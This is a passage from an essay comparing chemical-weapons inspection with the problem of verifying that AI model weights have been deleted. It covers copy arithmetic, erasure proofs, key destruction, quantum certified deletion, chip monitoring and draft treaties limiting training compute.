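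Copying also leaves the original weights unchanged, so examining them does not reveal how many copies people have made. Some developers are trying to build a fingerprint into the weights so that investigators can trace a modified version back to its source. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such signals are harder to preserve once anyone can download and alter the model. Even a durable fingerprint would identify only a copy that somebody had already found, just as by-products linked the sarin from Khan Shaykhun to Syria's precursor.

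### The arithmetic of copying

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of agent. If it had destroyed 99.9 per cent of that and hidden the rest, it would have kept 40 tonnes, more than twice Albania's entire stock. It would still have lost nearly all its capacity for chemical warfare.

Suppose instead that 1,000 people each have a copy of a model and 999 of them delete it. The last holder can still use the model fully and can replace the deleted copies. If every machine that receives a copy can make more at a gigabyte a second, the number of copies doubles every 17 minutes and passes 1,000 in under three hours. Russia would have needed factories and years to rebuild its stockpile, and the hidden 40 tonnes would not have helped it make more.

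Deleting most copies may still do some good. The last holder may be careful with the model or lack the chips to run it, and other people may not know whom to ask for it. But this benefit depends on how the last holder behaves, which an inspector can't verify.

The chance that everyone deletes falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If each of n holders deletes with probability p, and each decides independently, the chance that all the copies disappear is pⁿ:

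| Holders | Each deletes with 99% probability | Each deletes with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

If 1,000 holders each independently have a 99 per cent chance of deleting their copy, the chance that all the copies are deleted is about one in 23,000, and on average ten survive. For a 50 per cent chance that no copy survives, each holder would need a 99.93 per cent chance of deleting theirs.

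Real holders do not decide independently. A law with heavy penalties might persuade most of them at once, which would make the probability of complete deletion higher than the formula gives. But that probability cannot exceed the probability that the least reliable holder deletes their copy, so it is zero if one holder is certain to keep a copy, whatever the others do.

The formula also gives only the chance that deletion happened, and an inspector needs evidence that it did. Getting that evidence would require a list of everyone who has a copy, and no such list exists for published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says a downloaded model is impossible to retract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the same, and adds that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will install a corrected version.

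### Proving that a device is empty

Inspectors can prove some narrower claims about deletion. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik described a test for cheap devices such as industrial sensors. The test was meant to confirm that no malicious software remained on a device before its owner installed new code.

The tester sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device stores them and then sends them back. No program can compress truly random bits, so a device that returns them all correctly had no room for anything else.

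If the owner of a one-terabyte drive tries to keep 10 gigabytes of weights on it during the test, only 990 gigabytes of the random data will fit, and the owner has to guess the other 80 billion bits, with an even chance of getting each one wrong. At a gigabyte a second, transferring the data would take about 17 minutes in each direction. Perito and Tsudik also describe a faster version in which the device returns only a short value calculated from the random data, but its security depends on further assumptions about what an attacker can compute.

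The test assumes that the tester knows exactly how much memory the device has and that nobody has modified the hardware. Ordinary drives may not meet the first condition, because many can store more than their users can reach. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, where the user can reach only 900. The remaining 124 gigabytes could hold a model with more than 100 billion weights.

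The device must also be isolated from other computers during the test. Otherwise it could pass the random data to a second computer, keep the weights, and fetch the data back when the tester asked for it. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based test published up to 2019 relied on this isolation. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests that allow the device to communicate with another computer, provided that the connection is fairly slow.

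An inspector could avoid these difficulties by having the drive destroyed, but some methods of destruction may not work. NIST's draft advises against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because such methods may fail on dense modern storage. It also warns that cutting a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

Testing an erased drive or destroying it can prove that the drive no longer holds the weights, but neither can reveal whether the owner first copied them to another drive. For a published model, nobody knows which devices to test.

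### Destroying the key

Encrypting a file scrambles it so that nobody can read it without a secret number called a key. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless at once, including any that inspectors have never found. NIST calls this cryptographic erase and says it typically takes a fraction of a second.

NIST's draft recommends erasing data by destroying its encryption key only if the owner encrypted all the data before storing it and can destroy every copy of the key. If an unencrypted version was ever on the device, or might have been, destroying the key doesn't show that this version is gone. Backups of the key are another risk. The final guidelines, released in September 2025, also clarify when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the device (NIST, 2025).

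Inspectors would then have to account for the key instead of the terabyte file. A typical key is 32 bytes long. It is easier to guard than a model, but somebody can also write it on a slip of paper.

Chips also normally have to decrypt weights to run the model, which gives whoever controls the machine a chance to copy them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on a sealed module that would hold the weights, run the model and never release the file. The module would erase itself if it detected an intruder, and outsiders could check remotely that it was genuine before anyone loaded weights into it. It would also limit how fast information could leak out with the model's answers. At a megabyte a second, a terabyte would take about 12 days to leak.

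Inspectors would also want evidence that nobody had copied the weights before they went into the module. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes attaching a device to every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The devices would record checksums of everything that passed through, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any checksum. They would serve roughly the same purpose as the seals on a depot's doors, but they would not detect an employee carrying out a copy on a drive.

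A developer that installed all this before training a model might one day be able to give good evidence that it had destroyed the only usable copy. These measures come too late for any model whose weights have already left the developer's facilities. Developers of open-weight models publish files that anyone can read, so there is no key to destroy.

### Quantum certified deletion

A recipient of ordinary encrypted data can also claim to have deleted it, keep a copy, and wait for the key to leak. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts this with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe, and never had the key while holding it, has clearly given up its contents. No digital file has this property, but the paper's method gives data a similar one by storing it in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied.

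In their scheme, a sender, Alice, encodes random bits in qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits. She prepares each qubit in one of two ways, chosen at random, and does not tell the recipient, Bob, which. She uses the bits encoded the first way to hide the message and the others as a check.

To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the second way and sends Alice the results. She compares them with her check bits. If they match, she can be confident that the message is gone, because the same measurement destroys the bits Bob would need to recover it. If he had measured everything in the first way to save the message, he would have had an even chance of getting each check bit right. With 100 check bits, he would pass about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

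The proof holds even if Bob later gets the key, but he must not have it before he produces the proof. Broadbent and Islam point out that with both the qubits and the key, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid proof of deletion. This is a serious problem for AI models, because a user normally needs the weights in readable form to run the model, and a certificate of deletion is useless once the user has them in that form.

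Scale is also a problem, because applying the scheme directly to a terabyte of weights would require more than 8 trillion qubits, which Bob would have to store undisturbed until he used or deleted them. Apart from that storage, Alice and Bob need only simple equipment to prepare and measure single qubits.

Later work removes some of the restrictions. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to a sender who has only ordinary, non-quantum communications. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes schemes that combine certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. In principle, that might allow someone to run a model without ever having readable weights. But the weights would have to be protected from the start. Published weights are ordinary data, and putting one copy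 into quantum form would not affect the others.

### The Convention never proved completeness either

A sceptic could object that this argument holds AI to a standard the OPCW never met. Its inspectors certified only the destruction of declared weapons, and Libya's and Syria's declarations both turned out to be incomplete. Inspectors could likewise watch a company wipe its declared drives, then certify that it had deleted all its declared copies.

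Both certificates would be true, and both would leave open whether the owner had declared everything. But the certificate for chemical weapons would mean much more. Libya's first declaration left out about 6 per cent of its mustard agent, so destroying what it had declared still removed about 94 per cent. A company that declared 94 of its 100 copies and deleted them would still have the whole model.

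Chemical inspectors can also put rough limits on what might be missing. UNSCOM could not account for 1,735 tonnes of Iraq's precursors, but that quantity limited how much agent Iraq could have made from them. The limit was uncertain because many of the figures came from Iraq itself. Investigators looking for copies of a file have no production total to start from. If they find six undeclared copies, they cannot estimate how many others exist.

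The OPCW's inspectors could therefore achieve a great deal even while uncertain whether the declarations were complete. Destroying 72,304 tonnes of chemicals made the world safer regardless of what anyone had hidden. Deleting the declared copies of a model, however, achieves little unless the declaration is complete.

### Kind or degree

Some of the differences are only a matter of degree. A perfume bottle of nerve agent is as easy to hide as a drive of model weights, and people can copy the instructions for making the agent as easily as they can copy weights. The Convention's members relied on inspecting factories and controlling precursors to stop governments from using that knowledge, and never tried to delete it.

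Published weights are more like instructions for making sarin than like a stockpile. But using the instructions requires precursors, suitable equipment and enough skill to survive the work, whereas running a copied model requires chips and electricity, which anyone with enough money can buy or rent for ordinary purposes. A sufficiently capable model might also supply some of the skill needed to follow written instructions.

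A closed model on one company's servers is more like a stockpile, because it has guards, the servers keep logs, and many employees know where the weights are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden chemical depot or a hidden copy of the weights independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling inspectors within ten years. The chance that at least one person talks is then over 99 per cent for a depot known to 100 people, but 5 per cent for a drive that one person hides at home.

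(These figures are invented, and fear can make people much quieter. Assad's officers kept his bombs secret for more than a decade.)

Chemical weapons also deteriorate with age. A corroded shell becomes harder to fire and its agent may eventually be useless, so the weapons in a forgotten depot become less usable even if nobody destroys them. A weights file loses its commercial value when better models appear, but it can do the same harm in its tenth year as in its first if somebody keeps copying it to new drives.

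Bulk, decay, guards and witnesses affect how hard it is to hide weapons or weights, and a determined government can overcome all of them. Copying is a different kind of problem, because a material balance works on chemical agent since agent cannot multiply in storage, and better inspection would not change the fact that files can be copied.

### Checking chips and training instead

Because nobody can count copies, most proposals for international AI agreements concentrate on chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised AI chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that controlling chemical precursors is a strong analogy for controlling computing power, and that the OPCW's inspections are a precedent. The paper also cautions that all such comparisons have significant limitations.

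Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would have to verify that the declared uses of chips are as described and that there are no undeclared uses. These tasks are close to the OPCW's checks for correctness and completeness.

They propose six layers of checks that work largely independently, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all:

- security features built into the chips, which would keep a record of what each chip did
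- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other signs of activity
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The first three layers would give the most precise evidence, but much of the technology either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attacker. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes one person with a copied model.

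Other researchers would rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technology that is not ready. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, go further and propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They compare this to the American and Soviet inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads.

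Companies could object that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that foreign spies can already steal most of them, which may be true but won't reassure a company that hopes to improve its security. Inspectors with enough access might also copy the weights, creating another copy whose deletion would need to be verified, whereas an OPCW inspector could not carry a tonne of sarin out of a plant unnoticed.

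The most detailed draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to do so safely. It would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site.

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than several leading open-weight models of 2025 needed. They would monitor runs of more than 10²², and ban further training of older models beyond 10²³. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each monitored run in writing.

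Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat would need many more chips and would be easier to find. The draft provides for challenge inspections modelled on the Convention's, but its Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

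### Smaller models and cheaper computing

The limits would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the number would be 243 times lower after five years, and the 16 unmonitored chips could train in three days a model that had once taken them two years. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

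The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Verifying that restriction would raise the problem of knowledge again, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers had thought of and told each other. Scher and colleagues propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

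Smaller projects are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips was the part most likely to fail. They describe what could give away a data centre of each size:

| Size, in H100 equivalents | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building |
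| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner can also disguise a building, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips. A rough material balance for chips also has a large gap. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, public sources trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

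Cheaper computing also shortens the time that governments would have to react to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips for other uses, and total computing power doubles every six months, so after two years of the pause the follower would need less than six months.

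In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on invented costs and benefits, but the mechanism is plausible. It has no close parallel in the chemical case, because a hidden sarin shell does not become more powerful while inspectors look for it.

Even if these controls worked perfectly, they would mostly affect new models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) concentrates on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to later research. The draft treaty would deliberately let people keep using existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to load a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so someone with a copy could run it on chips that no inspector would visit.

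Scher and colleagues recognise this limitation. They write that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would take much more intrusive inspection. They therefore want the limits in place before anyone trains such a model.
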